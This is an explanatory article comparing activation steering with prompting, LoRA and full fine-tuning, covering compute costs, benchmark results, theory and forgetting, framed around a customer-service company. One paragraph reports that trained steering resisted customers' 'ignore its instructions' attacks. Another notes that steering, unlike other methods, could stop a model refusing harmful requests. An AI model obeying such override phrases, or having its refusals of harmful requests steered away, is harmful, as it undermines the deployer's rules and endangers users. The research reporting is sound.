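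A sparse autoencoder provides steering vectors without contrasting texts or example answers. It is a separate network that learns to express the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, match a recognisable topic or style. If one matches formal language, the developer can use it as a steering vector.

Somebody has to train the dictionary first, and Ostermann and colleagues report that this commonly takes 8 billion data points or more. If each data point is one token's activations, merely collecting them from an 8-billion-parameter model takes up to

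$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (8 \times 10^9) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOPs.}$$

That is about 270 times the compute of the company's full fine-tuning run, or 89 hours on one H100 at 40% of its peak speed, before training of the dictionary begins. The company could avoid this computation by downloading a dictionary, such as Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 models. But dictionaries exist for only a few families of models, as Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. Choosing the right feature from thousands also takes work, and in some comparisons dictionary features have not steered as well as simpler vectors.

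### Eight criteria for comparing the methods

Researchers first changed activations mainly to study how models work, but Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering has become a way of adapting models in its own right. By their keyword count, 188 abstracts at major language-research conferences and NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, concerned steering in 2025, up from 3 in 2020. Prompting was still far more common, with 1,795 abstracts.

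They rate each method on eight criteria. A plus in the table means researchers have commonly demonstrated the quality, a minus means they have repeatedly reported a weakness, and a zero means the evidence is mixed or thin.

| Criterion | Meaning | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Difference vectors | ReFT | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Stable effect across repeated trials and similar inputs | 0 | + | + | + | + | 0 |
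| Generalisation | Effect carries over to new settings | 0 | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity | Little change to other behaviour | 0 | − | 0 | + | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | Low cost to prepare and run | + | − | + | + | 0 | − |
| Data efficiency | Works with few examples | + | − | 0 | + | 0 | − |
| Composability | Combines well with other adaptations | + | − | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usability | Easy to apply and evaluate | + | − | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
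| Reversibility | Easy to undo | + | − | + | + | + | + |

The ratings summarise other researchers' experiments, and Ostermann and colleagues call them indicative. Prompting and difference vectors each have five plus signs and no minus. Difference vectors rate higher than prompting on reliability and specificity, and lower on composability and usability. The case for steering over prompting must therefore rest mainly on reliability and specificity. The plus for difference vectors' reliability applies only to inputs similar to the texts used to compute the vector.

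Steering is quicker to undo than fine-tuning, because software can switch a steering vector off between one request and the next by setting $\alpha$ to zero. But reversibility distinguishes steering less than its supporters sometimes imply. A developer can remove a LoRA adapter just as completely, and can undo full fine-tuning by loading a copy of the original model, if they have kept one. The minus for full fine-tuning reflects the view that going back means training again from the original model.

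Steering's adjustable strength, $\alpha$, is more distinctive. Turner and colleagues point out that $\alpha$ can take any value, whereas a word in a prompt is either there or not. The company could use a strong setting for complaints and a weak one for thank-you messages. A negative value pushes the model towards the opposite behaviour without needing a second set of examples. Panickssery and colleagues credit this fine control and averaging over many pairs of examples for the cases where steering added to the effect of a prompt.

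Steering may also work better than prompting when customers try to get around the company's rules, for example by telling the model to ignore its instructions. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) reports that a trained form of steering resisted such attacks when used to suppress a behaviour, while instructions in the prompt did not.

Ostermann and colleagues suggest fine-tuning for changes that should be lasting and apply everywhere, prompting for quick experiments, and steering for changes that are temporary or depend on the situation. The company wants brief, formal answers every time, so by this guidance it should fine-tune. Steering would make more sense if the right tone varied from customer to customer.

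### Where the saving comes from

Making a difference vector takes one forward pass over the texts, at 2 FLOPs per weight per token. The company's 200 pairs come to 80,000 tokens, so the calculation is

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 80{,}000 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{15} \text{ FLOPs.}$$

The full fine-tuning run took $4.8 \times 10^{17}$ floating-point operations, 375 times as many as making the steering vector. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, making the vector would take about three seconds and the training run 20 minutes.

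Most of this saving comes from using less text. Leaving out the backward pass reduces the work from 6 FLOPs per weight per token to 2, a factor of three. The remaining factor of 125 comes from using 80,000 tokens instead of the 10 million in the fine-tuning run. Fine-tuning on the same 80,000 tokens would take the company about ten seconds. The timings from Panickssery and colleagues fit this account. They used the same questions for both methods, and the GPU time differed by a factor of at least four, far short of the hundreds in the company's case.

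The saving therefore depends on a few hundred texts being enough. Studies cited by Ostermann and colleagues suggest that a difference vector needs 80 to 100 pairs per behaviour and that more pairs add little. On that evidence, the company's 200 pairs would be plenty for one behaviour. Fine-tuning might offer some of the same saving, because a change of style can also need far fewer than 5,000 examples.

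Searching for the layer and strength costs more than making the vector. Suppose that the company tries 32 layers at 14 strengths and has the model write a 128-token answer to each of ten test messages. The model then writes

$$32 \times 14 \times 10 \times 128 = 573{,}440 \text{ tokens,}$$

which takes $9.2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs, about seven times as much as recording the activations. Together, the two steps still need only about a forty-sixth of the computation of the fine-tuning run.

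The difference in time is smaller, because generating text is slow. If the software handles ten answers at once, the search takes 57,344 forward passes of about 5 milliseconds each on an H100, or about five minutes. Testing several steering strengths in the same batch could shorten the search, since they all use the same model weights.

The full search also produces 4,480 answers, which would take people 149 hours to read at two minutes each. The two-step search would produce 460 answers, which would still take 15 hours. The company would probably have another language model grade the answers first and then read only those from the best few settings. Panickssery and colleagues avoided the problem in their search for a layer by measuring the probability the model gave to each answer's letter, so the model didn't have to write any text.

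Steering could save the company at most 67 cents on computation, which is what its full fine-tuning run cost. It helps more with memory, because it needs only about as much as running the model does, an eighth of what full fine-tuning needs. But LoRA also needs little more memory than the model's own weights take up, so steering has almost no memory advantage over it.

The largest saving is in labour. At five minutes per answer, writing 400 answers for steering takes 33 hours, while writing 5,000 for fine-tuning takes 417. A model could write both versions of each steering answer to save still more time, but it could also write the fine-tuning examples.

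### Measured overheads

Once a steering vector exists, using it takes very little computation or memory. Wu calculates that, in a typical 7-billion-parameter model, the vector adds about 0.0002% to the computation for each token and about 0.02% to the memory used by a 4,096-token conversation. The true percentages are probably lower, because Wu's formulas omit much of the model's normal computation and memory use.

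Measured delays are still small, but much larger than these calculations suggest. Feng and colleagues timed several steering methods on Gemma2-9B with one H100, running questions from seven test sets one at a time. The methods included ITI and SADI, two earlier methods that change selected groups of activations, and AUSteer, which Feng and colleagues introduced.

| Method | Preparation for all seven tasks | Time to answer the test questions | Increase |
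|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | none | 53 min 12 s | |
| ITI | 18 min 39 s | 59 min 29 s | 11.8% |
| SADI | 14 min 41 s | 55 min 5 s | 3.5% |
| AUSteer | 14 min 41 s | 54 min 41 s | 2.8% |

AUSteer doesn't add a vector. It looks for individual activations that are consistently higher, or consistently lower, in the good text of each pair, and rescales at most 100 of them:

$$\hat{x}_i = x_i + \gamma_i x_i$$

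The factor $\gamma_i$ grows with the chosen strength and with the share of pairs in which the activation differs in the same direction. If an activation is higher in 90% of the pairs and the strength is 10, then $\gamma_i$ is 9 and the software multiplies the activation by 10. Feng and colleagues chose this approach because they found that some activations within a group helped with a task while others made the model worse at it, so a vector that moves the whole group has both effects.

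Rescaling 100 numbers takes negligible arithmetic, so most of the extra 2.8% in running time probably comes from interrupting the model's usual computation to change them. The 2.8% is also uncertain, because the average time per question rose only from 0.45 to 0.46 seconds, while repeated trials varied by 0.005 to 0.007 seconds.

AUSteer's 15 minutes of preparation covered 6,700 pairs and averaged about two minutes per task. On a 70-billion-parameter model with its weights compressed to 4 bits, preparation with 1,000 pairs for a single task also took about 15 minutes. Neither figure includes the search for the best strength and number of activations to change. The best strengths ranged from 8 to 100 across tasks and models, so a developer can't skip this search. Feng and colleagues describe a quick search with 100 test examples that took about five minutes for one task on an H100, more than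 twice the average preparation time per task.

*FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang et al., 2026) addresses a different weakness of ordinary steering vectors, which act on every message whether or not it needs steering. The method first measures how closely a message resembles those that need steering, and applies little or no change if the resemblance is weak. It then mixes several steering vectors in proportions that depend on the message, and a small trained network makes a final adjustment.

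FineSteer took 40.43 milliseconds per token on an A800 GPU, compared with 40.38 for AlphaSteer, a steering method that uses a fixed vector. Choosing a vector for each message added 0.05 milliseconds per token. Weng and colleagues didn't report the speed of an unsteered model, so these figures don't show how much steering slows a model down.

The training times of FineSteer and BiPO illustrate how much time a backward pass through the language model can add. FineSteer trained in 113 seconds on activations from an 8-billion-parameter model. It trains a small network to predict the recorded differences between good and bad answers, so the backward pass goes only through that network. BiPO trains a single steering vector with a form of preference training that needs a backward pass through the language model, and it took 8,951 seconds, or about two and a half hours. That is longer than the company's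 full fine-tuning run, so steering is not always faster than fine-tuning.

Wu points out that a short prompt takes little compute, and criticises papers that simply assert that steering takes very little. By the same kind of calculation, a 400-token prompt adds about 0.24% to the computation for each new token in a conversation of 4,096 tokens. That is far more than a vector adds, but few developers would notice either. Turner and colleagues also regard the context-window space saved by a vector as a small benefit now that some models accept millions of tokens, and they describe prompting as needing even fewer resources than their own method.

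### Access to the activations

To steer a model, a developer needs software that can read and change the model's activations while it generates an answer. A company can do this with any open model it runs itself. Panickssery and colleagues did it by modifying Llama 2 in PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks.

Customers of a closed model usually send and receive only text. In 2024, Turner and colleagues wrote that the interfaces to such models generally didn't expose activations, so their method wouldn't work there. A provider can still steer its own model or offer steering as a service. But steering can't replace OpenAI's fine-tuning service unless OpenAI gives its customers a way to change activations. Without one, they would have to rely on prompting or switch to a model they can run or tune.

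Even with an open model, steering takes more engineering than LoRA, which has mature software for both training and serving. ReFT has its own library, but in April 2026 Ostermann and colleagues reported that steering still relied on custom code and manual tuning. They called for collections of ready-made vectors and for tested advice on which layers to use. For the company, an engineer's day on such code would cost far more than the computing it could save.

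## Does steering match fine-tuning on the target behaviour?

Whether steering can replace fine-tuning depends mostly on how the developer obtains the vector. Difference vectors, which need no training, have usually done much worse than fine-tuning in direct comparisons. Steering methods that train on example answers have often matched LoRA, and sometimes full fine-tuning, but they need backward passes through the model.

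### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to make the model work a given concept into its answers, whatever the user asked. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the user wants a recipe, a good answer gives the recipe and mentions the bridge.

The concepts came from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features at four layers, two in each model, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training answers that contained it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. Fine-tuning used only the answers that contained the concept. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction about the concept that went before the user's message.

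Another language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it responded to the user ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single zero makes the score zero. A method therefore gets no credit for fluent answers that leave out the bridge, or for answers about the bridge that ignore the question. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five user messages, then scored the best strength on five other messages.

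| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | 0.64 | 0.71 | not tested | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
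| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The figure for full fine-tuning covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts, so its rank is uncertain. The gap between LoRA and difference vectors is too large to be due to chance. LoRA beat the sparse autoencoder on 82.5% of concepts, counting ties as half, while the difference vector beat the autoencoder on 58.7%.

Averaging across layers understates how well trained steering can do, because a developer would choose the better layer. ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction, scored about the same as LoRA at the earlier layer of each model and worse at the later one. LoReFT, the standard low-rank form of ReFT, beat LoRA at all four layers. Wu and colleagues group it with fine-tuning because of how it learns, but it also edits activations. This evidence suggests that steering vectors do worse when they are made without training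 on example answers, and that editing activations is not itself a handicap.

A direction that detects a concept reliably can also be poor at steering a model to produce it. The difference of means identified which of two texts contained the concept about 94% of the time, the best result of any method. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, did almost as well, but its direction scored only 0.098 when used as a steering vector.

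AxBench measures whether a model can bring up a given subject while still answering the prompt coherently. It doesn't check whether answers are correct, as a test of arithmetic or refund decisions would. Many of its concepts are close to single words, because the automatic labels for autoencoder features tend to miss more abstract qualities. A formal tone is like an AxBench concept in that it can appear in any answer, but the scores are a poor guide to whether steering could teach a model a company's returns policy.

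### Better directions without training

Poor labels may explain some of the sparse autoencoders' low score. If a feature is mislabelled, steering with it will bring up the wrong subject. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features of Gemma-2-9B using the tags that users gave their posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active through much of the text in posts with that tag and seldom active in other posts. They dropped rare tags and features with little apparent influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

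With these features, steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums. The comparison favours steering, however, because the LoRA score came from the original concepts. Prompting also did better with the new, simpler labels, and LoRA might have too. Prompting stayed ahead overall, but most of its lead disappeared when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at how well answers included the concept. They also found that the judging model gave a zero to some answers that matched the concept.

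Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure starts from the features and looks for concepts that fit them. A company would start from the behaviour it wants, and may find no feature for it. They also describe feature steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model, and think it is more useful for research than in production.

Difference vectors have improved as well. If most of the customer-service company's formal examples are about refunds and most of its friendly ones are about parcels, the vector will partly capture the difference in topic. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, filter out such differences without training. They collect activations for several concepts and subtract the average across all of them from the target concept's average. They then keep only the part of the result that lies in directions where the target's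 activations vary more than those of the other concepts.

To test the filter, they took ten AxBench concepts and drew about 90% of the example texts from one group of topics. Without the filter, the score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. With it, the score was 0.543. Their main results for Gemma-2-9B compare the filtered vector with an ordinary one and with a short instruction in the prompt:

| Test | No steering | Short prompt | Difference vector | Filtered vector |
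|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench concepts (0 to 2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Personality traits (0 to 100) | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Emotions (0 to 100) | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |
| Truthful, informative answers (0 to 100) | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |

Steering was worse than prompting at making the model bring up a subject, but better at making it take on a manner. Its advantage varied by model, and on Qwen3-8B the filtered vector led by only half a point on personality. Xenos and colleagues tuned the steering settings for each concept but used plain one-line prompts, which a developer could probably improve. Still, 23 people who rated 296 of the AxBench answers ranked the methods in the same order as the judging model. The table includes no fine-tuned model, so it supports steering as an alternative to a simple prompt but doesn't show how steering compares with LoRA.

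### Ten examples and a varying strength

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, did compare steering with LoRA, in a setting where a developer has very little data. Their method keeps the steering direction fixed but lets the strength vary from token to token:

$$h \leftarrow h + (c \cdot h + b)\, d$$

Here $d$ is the steering vector for a layer. The vector $c$ and the scalar $b$ determine how the steering strength depends on the current activations $h$. If $c$ is zero, the strength is always $b$ and the method becomes ordinary steering.

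They found $d$ by training a classifier on the activations of up to 200 prompts, labelled by whether each prompt contained the wanted quality. This needs no backward pass through the language model. They then trained $c$ and $b$ on ten example answers, which does need a backward pass. LoRA and ReFT were trained on the same ten answers.

The tests covered 11 tasks, such as solving school mathematics problems step by step, translating from English, writing code in C++ and making a text sound positive. The prompts didn't include instructions for the task, so the model had to get it from the steering or training. The table gives the average accuracy on ten of these tasks. It leaves out the eleventh, stopping a model from refusing harmful requests, because only the steering methods managed that.

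| Model | Steering, fixed strength | Steering, varying strength | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5 | 58.3 | 62.4 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 86.3 | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.6 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.1 | 88.4 | 77.9 | 84.9 |

Steering with a varying strength clearly beat LoRA on two models and lost to it on the smallest. On Llama-3.1-8B the two were effectively equal, since chance alone could shift the average by a point or two with only 50 test prompts per task. The comparison doesn't give each method the same information, because the steering methods had labelled prompts that LoRA couldn't use. Hsu and colleagues rightly argue that labels are much easier to collect than full answers. They also limited LoRA to rank 1 on one matrix per layer, though higher ranks brought no consistent improvement with so few examples.

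Averaged over the four models, steering at a fixed strength scored 82% on pompous vocabulary, against 77% for a varying strength. The two were within two points of each other on positive sentiment and on refusing unsafe requests. The varying strength did much better on mathematics (76% against 42%), translation (65% against 43%) and avoiding repetition (94% against 59%). Results differed widely between models, especially on mathematics, but the pattern makes sense, since a writing style needs about the same amount of steering at every word, unlike a calculation.

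Much of the effect of steering comes from the trained strength. When Hsu and colleagues replaced the steering vector in Llama-3.1-8B with a random direction, a fixed strength achieved 25% and a trained varying strength achieved 63%, compared with 84% for the proper direction. A varying strength can also steer two parts of one answer in opposite ways, which a fixed strength can't do. In one example, the model returned a positive version of a text in one field and a negative version in the next.

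### Why one vector can set a tone

Suppose that the company adds a fixed vector $w$ to the activations after the model's last layer. The model then scores the tokens by comparing the result with the token matrix $W_e$, so the vector's effect simply adds on:

$$(h + w)W_e^{\top} = hW_e^{\top} + wW_e^{\top}$$

The last term is the same for every message. It might raise the score of "Your" by 3 and lower the score of "Hi" by 1. If "Your" started at 1 and "Hi" at 3, they end at 4 and 2, so the answer opens formally whether it concerns a parcel or a refund.

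Suppose the company accepts returns within 30 days. One customer writes after 10 days and another after 50, so the answers should be "Yes" and "No". If the model ignores the deadline, it might score "Yes" at 2.0 and "No" at 1.5 for both customers. A fixed vector changes both pairs of scores by the same amounts, so it can change both answers to "No" but can't give the customers different answers.

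The outcome is different if the model already makes something of the dates:

| Customer writes after | "Yes" before | "No" before | "Yes" after steering | "No" after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 50 days | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Before steering, the model answers "Yes" in both cases. A vector that lowers the score for "Yes" by 0.5 makes both answers correct. The model had already scored the two cases differently, so the vector only had to move the cutoff to a point between their scores. It contains no information about dates.

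A vector added at an earlier layer can do more, because the remaining layers process it together with the message. For a small vector, the change in the output is approximately $J(h)\,w$, where $J(h)$ measures how strongly the output responds to a change in each activation. $J(h)$ differs from message to message, so the same vector can have different effects, but all of that variation comes from the frozen model. A fixed vector can therefore trigger a computation the model can already do, such as translating into French, but it can't supply a procedure the model lacks.

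### When a weight change equals an activation change

Fine-tuning has no such restriction, because changed weights multiply the activations and so add a different amount for every input. For a single weight matrix the relation is exact:

$$(W + \Delta W)h = Wh + \Delta W h$$

Adding $\Delta W h$ to the matrix's output has the same effect as changing the weights by $\Delta W$. For example, if the weight and input are single numbers, raising the weight from 2 to 2.1 adds 1 to the output when the input is 10, and 3 when the input is 30. A fixed shift can match only one of these increases, and a shift of 2, their average, would be off by 1 for both inputs.

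In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) turn LoRA adapters into steering vectors by measuring how a layer's activations begin to change as the adapter's strength rises from zero, then averaging this over many inputs. They also prove that the mean squared error of the averaged shift is at most $L^2Q^2/2$, where $L$ is the largest distance between the activations of any two inputs and $Q$ is the fastest rate at which the required shift varies with the input. When every input needs nearly the same shift, $Q$ is small and using a fixed vector adds little error. These vectors controlled behaviour more accurately than the other steering methods they tried, but they had to train the adapters first.

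A real layer is more complicated than one matrix. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out the relation for the step that processes each token separately, which in most current models has three matrices:

$$\mathrm{GLU}(h) = W_d\, m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h) \odot (W_u h)$$

The function $\phi$ is nonlinear, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries of two lists. Adding a small $\Delta h$ to the input changes the output by approximately

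$$W_d\left[\,s_g \odot (W_g\,\Delta h) + s_u \odot (W_u\,\Delta h)\right]$$

and changing the three matrices slightly changes it by approximately

$$(\Delta W_d)\,m + W_d\left[\,s_g \odot (\Delta W_g\, h) + s_u \odot (\Delta W_u\, h)\right]$$

The factors $s_g$ and $s_u$ depend on $h$ and are the same in both expressions. The bracketed parts are equal if $W_g\,\Delta h$ equals $\Delta W_g\,h$ and $W_u\,\Delta h$ equals $\Delta W_u\,h$. The remaining term, $(\Delta W_d)\,m$, is the effect of changing the last matrix and has no counterpart in the steering expression. A developer can add it by editing the activations after this step.

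Adila and colleagues edit the activations later, at the end of the layer, where an edit can also reproduce changes made to the attention step. They do this because a layer's output includes the activations that came into the layer and the result of its attention step, as well as the result of the three-matrix step. In the Llama model they measured, the three-matrix step made up only 40% to 70% of the output's size.

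The equivalence is only "first-order", meaning it ignores products of two small changes. If two weights act one after the other and each rises by 1%, the output rises by 2.01%, close to the first-order estimate of 2%. If each rises by 50%, the output rises by 125%, but the estimate is only 100%. The match therefore gets worse as training moves the weights further.

Steering can also lose information when a step's output is added to its input within a layer. Suppose one token enters the step as 3 and the step adds 1, while another enters as 1 and the step adds 3. Both come out as 4. Fine-tuning could double what the step adds, giving 5 and 7, but an edit made after the addition receives 4 in both cases, so it must change both tokens in the same way. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so the sum usually retains some information about each part, though an edit might need very large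 weights to extract it.

In practice, Adila and colleagues add a small trainable edit at the end of every layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$$

$W_1$ reduces the activations to eight numbers and $W_2$ expands them again. Adila and colleagues left out the nonlinear function in their main tests. Across six tests of common sense, mathematics and long inputs, their method's average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, with at most 0.04% as many trained weights. LoRA was about 2 points behind full fine-tuning on the two 1-billion-parameter models but 0.8 points ahead on Qwen3-4B, where the new method was 0.9 points behind. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 52,000 instructions and had its answers compared with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Full fine-tuning won 11.5% of the comparisons, their method 11.3% and LoRA 10.5%, and these results are too close to rank the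 three methods.

Like LoRA, the method needs example answers, a loss and a backward pass through the model. Its edit has almost the same form as the adapters that Houlsby and colleagues added to BERT in 2019, so whether to call it steering or parameter-efficient fine-tuning is largely a matter of taste. Its accuracy is not evidence that difference vectors, which avoid the backward pass, are accurate. For the company's model, the edits would have about 2 million weights and a rank-16 LoRA adapter would have 44 million, but this difference is too small to matter much for memory.

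Adila and colleagues also trained a single fixed vector for each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this came within 0.6 points of full fine-tuning on all three tests of common sense and reading, but was 4.3 points behind on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Two of the other three models also scored several points below full fine-tuning on GSM8K, and the third did not.

### Trained vectors that stay the same

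Fixed vectors did better in a larger experiment. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained one vector for each layer and added it at every token of every input. For Llama-3.1-8B, these vectors contain 131,072 numbers in total. Across 17 tasks and 18 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, average accuracy was 62.0% without adaptation, 74.6% with the vectors and 74.5% with LoRA. The tasks included sorting news stories, choosing the sensible ending to a story and answering science questions.

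Full fine-tuning reached only 71.8%, although in other studies it usually matches LoRA or does slightly better. Gröger and colleagues ran it in 16-bit arithmetic. If they kept no 32-bit copy of the weights, rounding could have erased many of the small updates, so this figure is weak evidence that a fixed vector beats full fine-tuning. The evidence that the vector matches LoRA is stronger, because the two scored within about a point of each other on every model and within 1.2 points on every task.

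They attribute the match to what LoRA adds to the activations, most of which points in nearly the same direction for every input. When they replaced LoRA's contribution with its average, a constant, the models kept 85% of the improvement on the 17 tasks. When they instead removed the constant and left only the varying part, the models kept 61%, or as much as 84% with another way of removing it, so either part could produce much of the improvement alone.

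The constant part kept less of LoRA's improvement when the base model couldn't already know the rule. Gröger and colleagues trained models to replace a word's first letter according to an arbitrary key, and to look words up in an arbitrary table. On these tasks the constant kept 74% of LoRA's improvement, compared with 88% for styles such as answering in French or like a pirate, and 92% for simple rules such as repeating the last word of the input. Vectors trained directly on the arbitrary tasks matched LoRA in one set of runs and achieved about four-fifths of its improvement in another, which used 160 training answers. A key or table with 26 entries is small enough to fit into a set of vectors, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would work for a long price list.

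Another test used saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its pretraining. After 9 billion tokens, a LoRA adapter could get the model to write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while fixed vectors worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the two methods were about equal. LoRA could teach the early model to write in scripts it had not yet learned, but the vectors worked only once the model had learned them during pretraining.

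Trained vectors scored much higher than untrained ones. On nine behaviours, including the manners, simple rules and arbitrary keys above, the trained vectors scored 0.68 out of 1 on average, and the best of three kinds of vector extracted from activations scored 0.17. On AxBench with Gemma-2-2B, the trained vectors scored 0.87 and a difference vector scored 0.21.

That result seems surprising given the original AxBench experiment, in which a trained vector scored 0.026, the lowest of twelve methods. Wu and colleagues trained that vector at only one layer, then rescaled it using the same range of strengths as for the extracted vectors. The rescaling may have moved it far from the strength at which it was trained. Gröger and colleagues found that a trained vector keeps at least 90% of its effect only between 0.8 and 1.34 times its trained length. They also had to choose the learning rate carefully,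 because the best rate varied by a factor of 1,000 across models and tasks, compared with 50 for LoRA.

Their 17 tasks mostly call for a short answer from a given set of options. A model that can already partly distinguish the right answer can do well once the dividing line is moved, as in the returns example. A fixed vector can do less for a long calculation, which may be why Adila and colleagues saw losses on GSM8K. But fixed vectors can improve mathematics too. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examines vectors trained by reinforcement learning, including one that acts just before the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That vector reached about 39% accuracy, as did one that bypassed the last layer's attention step, where the model brings in information from earlier tokens. Such a vector can hardly be working out the problem, so it more likely makes the model favour certain words that help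 its existing reasoning.

### Which behaviours, and how much data

A fixed vector can be enough to set a tone, a persona or an output language. If the developer has example answers, training the vector on them is the safest way to match LoRA. A difference vector may be enough for an emotion or a personality trait, where it has beaten short prompts, but it has performed poorly on other behaviours.

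Steering can also match fine-tuning on tasks with right answers if the model already has most of the ability. Fixed vectors trained on examples suit classification and multiple-choice questions. For step-by-step mathematics and translation, steering has usually worked better when the strength or direction of the edit can vary with the input.

Fine-tuning has the advantage over steering when the examples contain something the base model doesn't know. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), steering vectors fully reproduced the improvement from reinforcement learning on the video model Wan2.1, while a LoRA adapter of the same size recovered 70% of it. But when the examples taught an image model the faces of six fictional people, which no base model could have known, steering vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA adapter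 of the same size recovered more. Steering a language model would run into the same problem with a firm's own product codes or an invented programming language.

The amount of data changes which method is practical. With ten example answers and a couple of hundred labelled prompts, steering with a varying strength is a good alternative to LoRA on models of 7 billion parameters or more. The labelled prompts determine the steering direction, so the ten answers only have to set its strength. With tens of thousands of examples, trained edits to activations, LoRA and full fine-tuning have performed about equally well.

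The customer-service company has 5,000 examples and wants to change only the model's manner, so it could expect a trained vector and a LoRA adapter to make the model about equally brief and formal. A difference vector made from its 200 pairs would be quicker to try, but current evidence suggests it is more likely to leave the model not brief or formal enough. If the company also wants the model to learn its returns rules from the examples, LoRA is the better choice.

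## What each method does to the rest of the model's behaviour

The customer-service company tests its model for brevity and formality, so it could easily miss other changes. After fine-tuning or steering, the model might reply in English to customers who write in Spanish, or invent a delivery date because most of the example answers contained one. GPU-hours don't measure these side effects, and the company might first learn of them from complaints. Researchers measure such changes by testing the model on unrelated tasks before and after adapting it.

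### What models lose in fine-tuning

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Sixteen were popular downloads from Hugging Face, tuned for mathematics or coding. Tang and colleagues trained the other three to estimate the nutritional content of meals. The tuned models were much better at their tasks, but their scores for general abilities fell by 33.2 points on average.

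| Tuned for | Target task, before and after | Another ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (8 models) | Competition problems solved: 11.3%, 56.0% | Formatting instructions followed: 71.3%, 52.7% |
| Coding (8 models) | Programming problems solved: 20.1%, 55.5% | Correct answers to questions in a conversation: 95.9%, 62.2% |
| Nutrition (3 models) | Average error: 35.3, 16.4 | Replies in the user's language: 77.3%, 1.9% |

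One nutrition model answered "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate figure. Every message in its training data described a meal, so it had learned to answer every message with numbers.

These are severe cases, and some of the loss may reflect a change in how the model responds rather than missing knowledge. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that most of the damage appeared in tests where the model writes its own answer, such as coding and following instructions. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense stayed fairly stable.

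Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, give an approximation that helps explain why some training runs do more damage than others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pre}}(\theta_0 + \Delta\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pre}}(\theta_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\, \Delta\theta$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the loss on the pretraining text, $\theta_0$ denotes the weights before fine-tuning, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change that fine-tuning makes to them. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves upwards in each direction. There is no linear term in $\Delta\theta$ because pretraining ends near a point where the gradient is zero. Doubling the change therefore quadruples the increase in loss, and a small change has very little effect.

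The direction of the weight change also matters, because the loss has high curvature in some directions and almost none in others. This may be why Joshi and colleagues could not identify the harmful runs from how far the weights had moved.

### LoRA and the learning rate

LoRA's reputation for limiting forgetting comes largely from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), which measured forgetting in Llama-2-7B models by their average accuracy on three tests of common sense and science. After training on coding instructions, the fully tuned model scored 41.4% and a rank-64 LoRA model scored 50.9%. After training on mathematics, the scores hardly differed, with 55.9% for full fine-tuning and 56.7% for LoRA at rank 256. LoRA models with lower ranks forgot less but also learned less.

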